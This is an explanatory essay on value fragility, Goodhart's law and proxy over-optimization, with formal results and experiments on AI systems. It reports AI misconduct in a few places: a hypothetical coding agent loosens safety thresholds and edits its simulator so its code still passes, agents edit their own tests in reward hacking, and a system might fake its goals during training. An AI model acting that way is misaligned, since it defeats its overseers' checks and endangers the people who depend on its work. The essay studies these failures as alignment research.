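# Whether experiments on present AI models can tell us if human values survive superhuman optimization

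## What value fragility claims and why present tests may miss it

Value fragility is the claim that a powerful optimizer pursuing almost the right values would still produce a nearly worthless outcome. An optimizer is any process that searches among possible outcomes and brings about the ones that score best by some standard. In the debate about advanced AI, the claim helps explain why a system far more capable than people might do enormous harm with goals that look close to human ones. Nobody can safely test this on such a system, so researchers run weaker tests on present models, whose output people can mostly check. They disagree about what the results imply for far more capable systems.

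WebGPT is a convenient small case. OpenAI built it in 2021 as a version of the language model GPT-3 that browses the web before answering a question. People chose which of its answers they preferred, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those preferences. For each new question, the researchers could then have WebGPT write 64 answers and keep the one that the second model scored highest. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), this method beat a version of WebGPT tuned with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step toward higher scores. Even keeping the best of four answers significantly increased human preference for the results.

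If OpenAI had then built a vastly stronger system to optimize for the same ratings, WebGPT's good record would have offered some limited reassurance. It shows that using the ratings to choose from 64 ordinary attempts yields better answers. A much stronger system could find answers that WebGPT would not write once in a billion attempts, and nobody has rated answers like those.

### The thesis

The name comes from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Unless a goal system that inherits human morality reliably and in detail shapes the future, he wrote, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". His best-known example is boredom. Imagine a mind with nearly the whole of human value in it, lacking only the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one superb experience and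 replay it until the end of time. Or imagine a mind that has everything except a concern for conscious experience. It would go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible.)

The thesis is a little narrower than its reputation. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one quality whose loss alone would destroy all value, but he grants that some value would survive the loss of certain others. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most damage.

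Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not see the endless replay as pointless, because it would lack the standard by which humans judge it so. Human boredom is a particular product of evolution. Most possible systems that maximize some quantity would explore only as long as exploring helped them maximize it, then repeat the best thing they had found.

In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws out a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular ingredient of value. If two agents have slightly different values and one optimizes the future very hard for its own, the other should expect to find little in that future worth having. The argument isn't specific to machines. Carlsmith asks whether two utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure would each ruin the universe by the other's standards, and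 he sees nothing in the abstract argument to rule that out.

### Proxies, judges and nats

*True value* is what people actually want, as opposed to any measure of it. A *proxy* is the measurable or learned stand-in that developers train a system to maximize. For language models, the proxy is usually a *reward model*, which learns from human or machine comparisons to score outputs. WebGPT's second model was a reward model. The *judge* is the person or model whose verdicts developers use to train or test the system. In WebGPT, the judges were the people who compared answers.

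A judge's verdict can also differ from true value. OpenAI notes that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, but sets the problem aside to keep the mathematics simple. Experimenters often design their experiments to set it aside too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans and treats its score, the *gold reward*, as true value.

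*Optimization power* is how far a process can push outcomes toward what scores highly and is otherwise improbable. The common gauge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible output. Writing $\pi$ for the optimized policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting one,

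$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, taken over outputs drawn from the optimized policy. OpenAI gives a special case in which a procedure keeps drawing outputs from the original model until one falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's original probability, so ten nats corresponds to a set that the original model would hit about once in 22,000 tries.

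What OpenAI did with WebGPT's 64 answers is *best-of-n* sampling: draw n outputs and keep the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence has a neat formula, and the derivation is short. Give each output a rank u, the fraction of the model's ordinary outputs that it beats on the proxy. For a single ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives $\ln n + (n-1)\,E[\ln u]$, and $E[\ln u]$ works out at $-1/n$. Hence

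$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-4 sampling applies about 0.6 nats of optimization, best-of-64 about 3.2, and best-of-1,000 about 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion. Best-of-n is therefore a weak optimizer, so people who want more optimization use reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that with reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarization, it could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. *Over-optimization* is the range beyond that point, where further gains on the proxy lower true value.

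Many papers used the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. After a handful of draws, the better output is nearly always selected and further draws change almost nothing, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The derivation above assumes that ties don't happen. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same output twice in n draws, as with long answers, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers.

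The same number of nats can also have different effects, because KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, and the direction of the change matters at least as much. OpenAI found that best-of-n was more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes a formal case where a policy earns arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true value, because the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous.

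### How a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation, first made about economic policy, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, which MIRI's online summary, *New paper* (2018), illustrates with examples from basketball.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind, and it is unavoidable when the proxy is inexact. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is six foot three according to MIRI's summary. In the simplest case, goal and noise both follow normal distributions centred on zero with the same spread. An option that scores 6 on the proxy then has a true value of 3 on average, and one that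 scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. A stronger optimizer therefore still does more good than a weaker one, so regressional Goodhart of this simple kind can't produce a worthless future.

In extremal Goodhart, the optimizer reaches states so unusual that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to eight foot eleven because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits the observed range but omits terms that matter only outside it. Or the world may work differently outside that range, so that even a proxy that fit the observed range perfectly would mislead.

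Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, like a person who plays basketball to grow taller. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the proxy for its own aims, as aspiring basketball players do when they lie about their height. This matters most for AI when the system being optimized is the agent, and raises its score by influencing the reward model or the people who judge it.

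Carlsmith bases the argument for value fragility on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose a slightly wrong set of values correlates with the right one across a limited range of options. Extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the correlation may break down. If it does, we can't infer anything about how good an outcome is by the right values from the fact that it is the best possible by the wrong ones. We should then expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to anybody.

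The argument depends on that condition. Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to give a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Formal results supply part of that account, under assumptions of their own. The WebGPT record is weak evidence either way, because at 3.2 nats the search has barely left the range the ratings came from.

### Understanding values and being moved by them

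Much of the evidence people offer against value fragility is about whether AI systems understand human values, which is a different question. Language models can explain jokes and predict fairly well what people will call cruel or unfair. But a system can understand a value, in the sense of predicting what people who hold it would say and choose, without selecting actions because they serve it. A successful fraudster, for example, understands very well what his victims care about. A powerful optimizer's effect on the world depends on what it selects actions to achieve.

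Training also corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a system with false beliefs makes false predictions, so its errors show up, but a goal that matches the intended one on every test case is not corrected, even if it differs elsewhere.

A model's understanding of human values still matters because it can shape what another system pursues. Developers could take a model that judges outcomes much as people do and train another system to pursue the outcomes it rates highly, which is roughly how they already use reward models. Whether that is enough depends on how accurate the ratings remain for outcomes that an optimizer has found by searching for high scores. An ordinary test of moral questions can't settle this, because the people who wrote it didn't make a billion attempts to find the model's mistakes.

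### Grace's faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that values are more fragile than other complicated things that models learn. Yudkowsky's examples each set an entire component of value to zero, which implies little about the small errors she would expect from a system that learned from a great deal of data. The same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong at once, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace suspects that people forget boredom in the same way when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan in 2009.

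She adds that people differ from one another even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell within that range might be no worse than one in the hands of some other person. On this view the question is how close to human values is close enough, and nobody knows the answer. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goals during training, because its real goals could be any distance from human ones.

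Grace's objection seriously weakens the argument from missing ingredients. It weakens the extremal argument less, because a face generator draws samples that resemble its training pictures rather than searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers instead adjust an image to maximize one output of a classifier, the result is often noise and odd texture that no person would recognize as the object. The generator's low error rate is therefore evidence about typical outputs, not the extreme ones that value fragility concerns. Grace can reply that nobody has to build systems that optimize this hard, and that economic pressure may favour milder ones. Carlsmith also considers the assumption of extreme optimization open to question. If it is false, value fragility could be true but matter rather little.

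Omissions are also harder to notice in values than in faces. A missing nose in a generated face is obvious at a glance, but nobody can see that quickly what a thirty-year plan for an economy lacks.

### Two gaps between present tests and the superhuman regime

Present tests therefore differ from the superhuman regime in two ways. Their optimizers are weaker, and their judges can still check the output. One would expect a superhuman system to change both, but either can change without the other. A chess engine plays far better than any human, yet anyone who knows the rules can verify a checkmate. A committee that picks the best of four forecasts of a drug's effects over thirty years applies less than one nat of optimization, but may have no idea whether it picked well.

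Each gap needs its own kind of evidence. To test the effect of a stronger optimizer, researchers have to raise optimization power step by step and track whether true value keeps rising, levels off or falls, using a measure that stays reliable throughout. A fixed gold reward works here because it removes the fallible judge from the experiment. To study output that judges can't check, researchers have to put the fallible judge back and use tasks on which the system knows more than the judge but the experimenters have the right answers, so that they can count the errors the judge misses. (Judges may improve along with the systems, perhaps with AI help, and then their rate of improvement matters.) It would be impressive if a proxy held up under 50 nats of pressure against a gold reward, but that result wouldn't show what happens when the people who supplied the ratings were wrong.

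## What a passed test proves about stronger optimization

Suppose testers could recognise every failure they saw, and they found none in a million independent outputs from a model. A short derivation, which does not come from a published paper, gives in nats what this result guarantees about a policy that optimizes harder.

Let e be the failure rate of the policy the testers sampled. The chance that N samples all pass is $(1-e)^N$, which falls below 5% once e exceeds about 3/N. So if all N samples pass, e is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

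Now take a second policy, K nats away from the first, and call its failure rate q. If we record only whether each output failed and throw away everything else about it, the divergence between the two policies can't grow. Hence

$$q\ln\frac{q}{e}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-e}\le K.$$

On the left, the terms that involve q alone never add up to less than −ln 2, and the rest is at least q ln(1/e). Rearranging gives

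$$q\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/e)}.$$

For a million samples without a failure, ln(1/e) is about 12.7. A policy one nat away from the tested one can fail at most 13% of the time. At 3.2 nats, the distance of WebGPT's best-of-64 sampling, the limit is 30%. At about 12 nats the limit reaches 100%, so the million samples no longer rule out any failure rate.

The bound is close to the best possible. At one nat, a policy that shifts probability onto failures and leaves everything else in proportion would fail about 10% of the time. Getting a much better bound requires knowing something about how the second policy was produced. In best-of-n, for example, the winner can fail only if at least one of the n draws is a failure, so the failure rate is at most n times e. For best-of-64, this lowers the bound from 30% to 0.02%. But this bound also reaches 100%, at about 330,000 draws or 11.7 nats, and then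 no longer guarantees anything.

More testing lowers the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of samples. For a policy 10 nats away, keeping the limit at 50% requires about six billion clean samples, and keeping it at 1% requires a number of samples with more than 400 digits.

Optimization might well push the stronger policy away from failures. But confidence beyond a dozen nats needs a basis other than the clean samples, most obviously a guarantee about the proxy itself.

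### A railway with one wrong number

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how useful such guarantees are. In their model, developed at Dovetail Research, humans assign each state x of the world a value f(x). Training gives an agent a value function g. The agent's developers can't make g equal to f, but can guarantee that g resembles f in some specified way. They then deploy the agent, and its optimizing power k grows without limit.

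An optimizer, in this model, takes k, g and a starting distribution p over states, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions. With no power, it leaves p unchanged. More power never lowers the expected value of g. As power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where g is as near its maximum as one likes, and the expected value of g approaches that maximum. The standard example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which for a finite set of states gives

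$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

A value function g is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, the expected human value f ends up at or below η. It is *catastrophic* if η is the minimum of f. The definition is demanding, because a single optimizer that yields an expected human value above η disqualifies g.

In the railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. Humans value sending both trains straight on at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent has the same values except that it assigns the crash 1.0. If the researchers accept any agent that disagrees with humans on at most a quarter of the states, this agent passes, because they differ on only one of the four.

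Cross and colleagues prove the general version. If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy passes whenever the test allows even one wrong state. Twenty switches have over a million possible states, so the test would have to detect an error rate of one in a million. If humans regard many states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy is easier to detect, because it must be wrong about every one of those states and at least one more.

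These theorems concern the limit of unlimited power. What an experimenter would see on the way there depends on the starting distribution, which the paper leaves open. Suppose a crash starts out at one in a million and the other three settings are equally likely. Running the Boltzmann optimizer on the agent's values then gives these figures:

| Power k | Nats from start | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
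|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 127 | 6.7 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 91% | 0.08 |

The agent clearly succeeds up to k = 50. An agent with exactly the human values would also score 0.90 there, and telling the two apart would take thousands of runs.

### Spikes

Cross and colleagues show that the problem also arises in a continuous world, so it doesn't come only from treating the world as a short list of states. They model this world as an n-dimensional cube on which both value functions vary without jumps. Training guarantees that, for states drawn from some sampling distribution, g and f differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. They prove that a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee however small α and β are, and whatever humans value.

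The construction starts from f and adds a spike that raises g to 1 at the state humans rate lowest. A few further adjustments make that state the only maximum. The spike can be so thin that samples land on it less often than β allows, and the optimizer then climbs it to the state humans rate lowest.

A thin spike sounds contrived, and Cross and colleagues agree that their proxy is not particularly natural. But in many dimensions, the spike doesn't have to be sharp to go undetected. A region half as wide as the world in each of 100 dimensions fills less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the world's volume, so a uniform sample of any practical size would miss a gentle bump there.

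A guarantee that held at every state would be enough. If g never differed from f by more than α, then g could be at most α too high at its own maximum and at most α too low at the truly best state. The state that maximizes g would therefore have at most 2α less human value than the best state. But sampling can't establish this guarantee, because it measures how common errors are, and a single large error can change which state maximizes g.

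### Every value present, in the wrong proportions

Grace doubted that a system trained on a lot of data would leave out a whole ingredient of human value. Suppose she is right and the agent cares about everything people care about. Cross and colleagues model this by writing human value as a function that increases with each attribute on a list. The agent's value function also increases with each of these attributes but may trade them off differently.

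Such an agent always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling, and it can end up anywhere on that frontier. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weightings of the two, it serves as many meals as the budget allows and gives up on satisfaction completely.

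The harm from wrong proportions depends heavily on the shape of the frontier. Say that humans value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, where a and b can't be negative. If the two attributes trade one for one, so that a + b can't exceed 1, the agent puts everything into b and humans get half of what they could have had. If the frontier is a quarter circle, they get 80%. Neither outcome is close to worthless. For a total catastrophe, the frontier must contain a point that is worse for humans than every other feasible state. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". Unless the frontier contains something terrible, wrong proportions are a weaker argument for value fragility than hidden spikes.

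This part of the model builds on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which considers an agent whose reward function covers only some of the attributes people care about. The paper gives conditions under which optimizing that reward indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low utility. The attributes compete for resources, so as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that the reward does include. Maximizing the reward therefore reduces every omitted attribute to its minimum.

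Optimizing a proxy that omits some of what we value isn't always a disaster. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth criticizes Compactness, a condition that is supposed to guarantee one. Compactness requires that, among the states that resources allow, those above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Neth thinks this is too weak in one respect, because the omitted attributes may have a floor that stops them from falling far enough to cause a disaster. In his example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit $2^x+2^y$ to 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and no beauty. Compactness holds wherever the world started, but value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if it started at (3, 3) and rises slightly from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

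He argues that compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even when utility has one. He proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute be above its minimum today and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum be worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. The world that starts at (3, 3) meets the condition, but the one that starts at (2, 2) doesn't.

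Actual Balance is more plausible in the real world than Compactness, since it requires only that present conditions are partly due to attributes we can't measure. However, Neth's results describe the end point of optimization, and he stresses that they don't show how soon things go wrong. An experiment in which a proxy works well is compatible with all of these results.

### How bad is catastrophic?

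In the strict sense used by Cross and colleagues, a catastrophic proxy brings about the worst possible state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that only a malicious agent would aim for that state. The usual worry about AI is that a system whose goals have little to do with ours will do harm as a by-product.

They propose two reference points. *Baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution over possible histories, where simplest means having the shortest program. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

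$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline. In the paper's toy world, people gradually move toward a place they like on a 48-by-48 grid. The baseline there is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half. The paper's more intuitive example is the video game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. Replacing every block with a random one would destroy the city, but for a player with a phobia of spiders, that is still far better than the worst outcome, a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

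Carlsmith's argument predicts an outcome about as good as one picked at random, which is close to orthogonal value. The railway example has a worse outcome than the argument needs, since the agent's favourite setting of the switches is worth 0 and a random setting is worth 0.5 on average. A spike at any ordinary worthless state is enough for value fragility. It doesn't have to be at the worst state in the world, and there are far more ordinary worthless states.

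### How many bits a safe objective needs

If it isn't enough for an objective to resemble human values, how much information about them must it contain? The same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, had taken up this question in March 2026 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a designer who fixes in advance a proxy $\hat r$ for the true reward function $r^*$. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The agent knows exactly how the world works and picks whatever policy maximizes the expected proxy reward.

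The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Each outcome o therefore has an *attainability*, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$. This is how likely an agent that knows the world and aims for o is to bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and have nothing to do with which outcomes are attainable. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$, then the information that the proxy carries about the true reward satisfies

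$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

Here Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximizes the best objective anyone could choose without knowing anything about human preferences or the environment.

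With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01, the divergence between the two coins is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with probability above one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about human preferences. If that limit is one in a trillion, it needs at least 2.3 trillion bits.

The agent works down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can bring about. If one outcome in a million is attainable, it typically has to go about a million entries down. The designer doesn't know where it will stop, so good outcomes have to be common throughout the upper part of the list. Because the rewards are independent, nothing learned about one entry helps with the next, and each requires its own 2.3 bits.

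A person's choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so meeting the smaller requirement would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. Meeting the larger one would take nearly 300 comparisons from everyone alive, and that much information wouldn't fit in a reward model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, which holds about 1.1 trillion bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be even larger. They describe a coding agent for which specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

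The input values are open to dispute. An early version of the March paper used roughly the same baseline, an agent that competently pursues an unrelated goal, to define catastrophe. Its authors later called that definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to achieve, which isn't obvious. But the baseline value matters less than one might expect, and much less than attainability does. Lowering the baseline term from 0.01 to $10^{-100}$ raises the bits required per entry only from 2.3 to about 165.

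Independence is the most important assumption, and real preferences are far from independent. Someone who dislikes one blackout will also dislike one that starts a second later. Marklund and colleagues try to allow for this with a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with rewards identical within a group and independent between groups. The bound keeps its form but now depends on the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group.

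They then argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. If so, a group of a million outcomes is no easier to reach than any one of them, and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits. But if each member is attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement falls to less than four bits. Reality is somewhere between these cases, and the theorem doesn't determine where. The bound is a good reason not to assume that a small set of ratings is enough to describe what people want. It doesn't establish how much information would be enough, or that learning human values is infeasible.

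### Goldilocks' Law

Few bits can still be useful if the agent doesn't push too hard. Marklund and colleagues model a restrained agent that chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

$$\lambda\,E_P[\text{proxy reward}]-d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The number λ is the optimization pressure. The solution has the same Boltzmann form as the optimizer in the railway table. They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some positive pressure for which the agent does better than its uninformed starting point. The only condition is that some of those starting policies may turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

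The law is encouraging but hard to use, because it guarantees only that some suitable combination of proxy and pressure exists. It doesn't guarantee that a given proxy has a safe range that anyone can find in advance. On the railway, the best pressure is around k = 50, but no one could tell that from the agent's own values. Finding it requires measuring true value as the pressure rises, as in the over-optimization experiments that use a gold reward.

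How an agent is restrained also matters. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which choose at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one. The sample-size bound helps explain their appeal. Choosing from the top 1% of a tested policy's outputs makes no output more than a hundred times as likely as before, so after a million clean samples, such a quantilizer fails at most 0.03% of the time. Some other policies at the same distance from the tested policy, 4.6 nats, could fail 42% of the time.

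### Would training find the bad proxies?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they note that they haven't shown training is likely to produce one. A forecast depends on that likelihood, which existence alone doesn't establish. Any theorem has infinitely many false proofs, for example, but mathematicians mostly avoid them.

Estimating the likelihood requires a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. A natural choice is a simplicity prior, which makes a function less probable the longer its shortest program is, and some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. But the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for human values plus a spike at the worst state, which would make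 catastrophe likely. In another language the same function might need an enormous program. As Cross and colleagues point out, the choice of language can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes. The definition of orthogonal value has a similar weakness, because one could construct a language in which the best possible Minecraft city is the simplest state, a case that Marklund and colleagues dismiss as pathological.

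An optimist can fairly reply that nobody trains models in a pathological language, and that in any ordinary language, human values plus a spike take longer to describe than human values alone. I think this reply deals with the spike in the proof, but a more ordinary danger remains. Human values take a long time to describe, so a preference for simplicity may favour something shorter that happens to agree with them on the training data.

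The March paper gives an example that isn't contrived. A utility company rewards a coding agent for having few power outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The objective is short and sensible, but maximizing it creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

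A flaw can also be improbable at any particular place and still be likely to exist somewhere. If a world has a million regions, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a false peak higher than any real one, there is a 63% chance of at least one. A strong enough optimizer would find it. Real flaws are probably not independent, and nobody has measured how common they are, so the theorems can't justify a confident prediction of catastrophe. But they do show that we can't infer from a low average error that the proxy's maximum is safe.

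### Tests that good and bad objectives both pass

Despite all these objections, experimenters can still learn from the setting that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which simple or random behaviour is safe and causing a catastrophe takes competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there whatever its objective, because it lacks the skill to pursue it. A coding agent that acts at random is unlikely to black out a city, since it would need considerable skill just to get one change to the code accepted.

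Testing weak agents for catastrophic behaviour reveals very little about their objectives. If an agent with a good objective passes 99.9% of the time and one with a disastrous objective passes 99%, a pass raises the odds in favour of the good objective by less than 1%. Repeating the test helps only if the runs are independent and the small difference is real. If weak agents behave identically under both objectives, no number of runs will distinguish them. Marklund and colleagues reach the same conclusion about alignment methods, which may look effective in one study and fail under harder conditions.

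A failed test is different. An agent that edits its own tests reveals a flaw in its objective even if it is too weak to do any damage with it, and most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless in just this way. Designers can usually patch each one once they have seen it. According to the March paper, the difficulty is that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. (The authors see some hope in agents that keep learning what people want after deployment.)

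How much a weak test reveals therefore depends on whether a bad objective leaves visible traces before the agent is competent enough to do serious harm. In some domains it clearly does. Where it doesn't, experimenters have to make the harmful outcome reachable, for instance by giving the agent more optimizing power in a simulation. In the railway example, the flawed agent at k = 10 crashes about once in 140,000 runs, so a thousand runs without a crash would be unsurprising. At k = 150, the first simulated run would probably end in a crash.

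## Extrapolating measured over-optimization to stronger optimizers

Experimenters can increase optimization in steps, measure true value at each step, and extend the resulting curve to optimizers that don't exist yet. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI took the first careful measurements of this kind in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and many later experiments copy their design. Their measurements followed smooth curves with simple formulas. One formula passed a test of prediction, but the test covered only a short distance, so it gives limited support for applying the formulas to much stronger optimizers.

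### A reward model in place of people

Over-optimization is expensive to measure with human judges, because the effects are small and each point on a curve takes many judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which OpenAI had already built for its InstructGPT language models. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

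They then optimized the language model's responses against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured gold scores in standard deviations and set the starting model's average to zero. As optimization increased, the gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell.

One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidate answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it chose a tornado full of sharp debris (−0.34), and from 30,000, a pothole (0.55). Gold scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also rates the pothole slightly above the sponge, which few people would do.

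### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, they fit

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The values of a and b depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial rate of improvement and b measures how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where the slope, a − 2bd, is zero, and its value there is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its divergence in nats.

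For reinforcement learning, the same steps give a peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and a return to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If both methods peaked at 10 nats, best-of-n would have lost all its gains by 40 nats and reinforcement learning by about 74.

As proxies got larger, b fell smoothly enough that the peak gold score could be predicted from proxy size. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, while a larger policy made little difference to where the gold score peaked. The paper attributes the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since simple regressional Goodhart can't make the gold score fall.

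In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same over-optimization, so the paper warns against using KL to compare optimization methods. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported that, at equal average reward, human judges found best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

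So even if someone knew how many nats separate a superhuman system from the model it started as, they wouldn't know where to put it on either curve.

### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula, fitted only to the earlier data, predicted the new scores well.

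It also covered a modest distance, reaching 1.7 times as far as the old range in KL divergence and only 1.3 times as far in d, the variable in which the formula is a parabola. Many smooth curves can stay close to a parabola over an extra 30% of its range.

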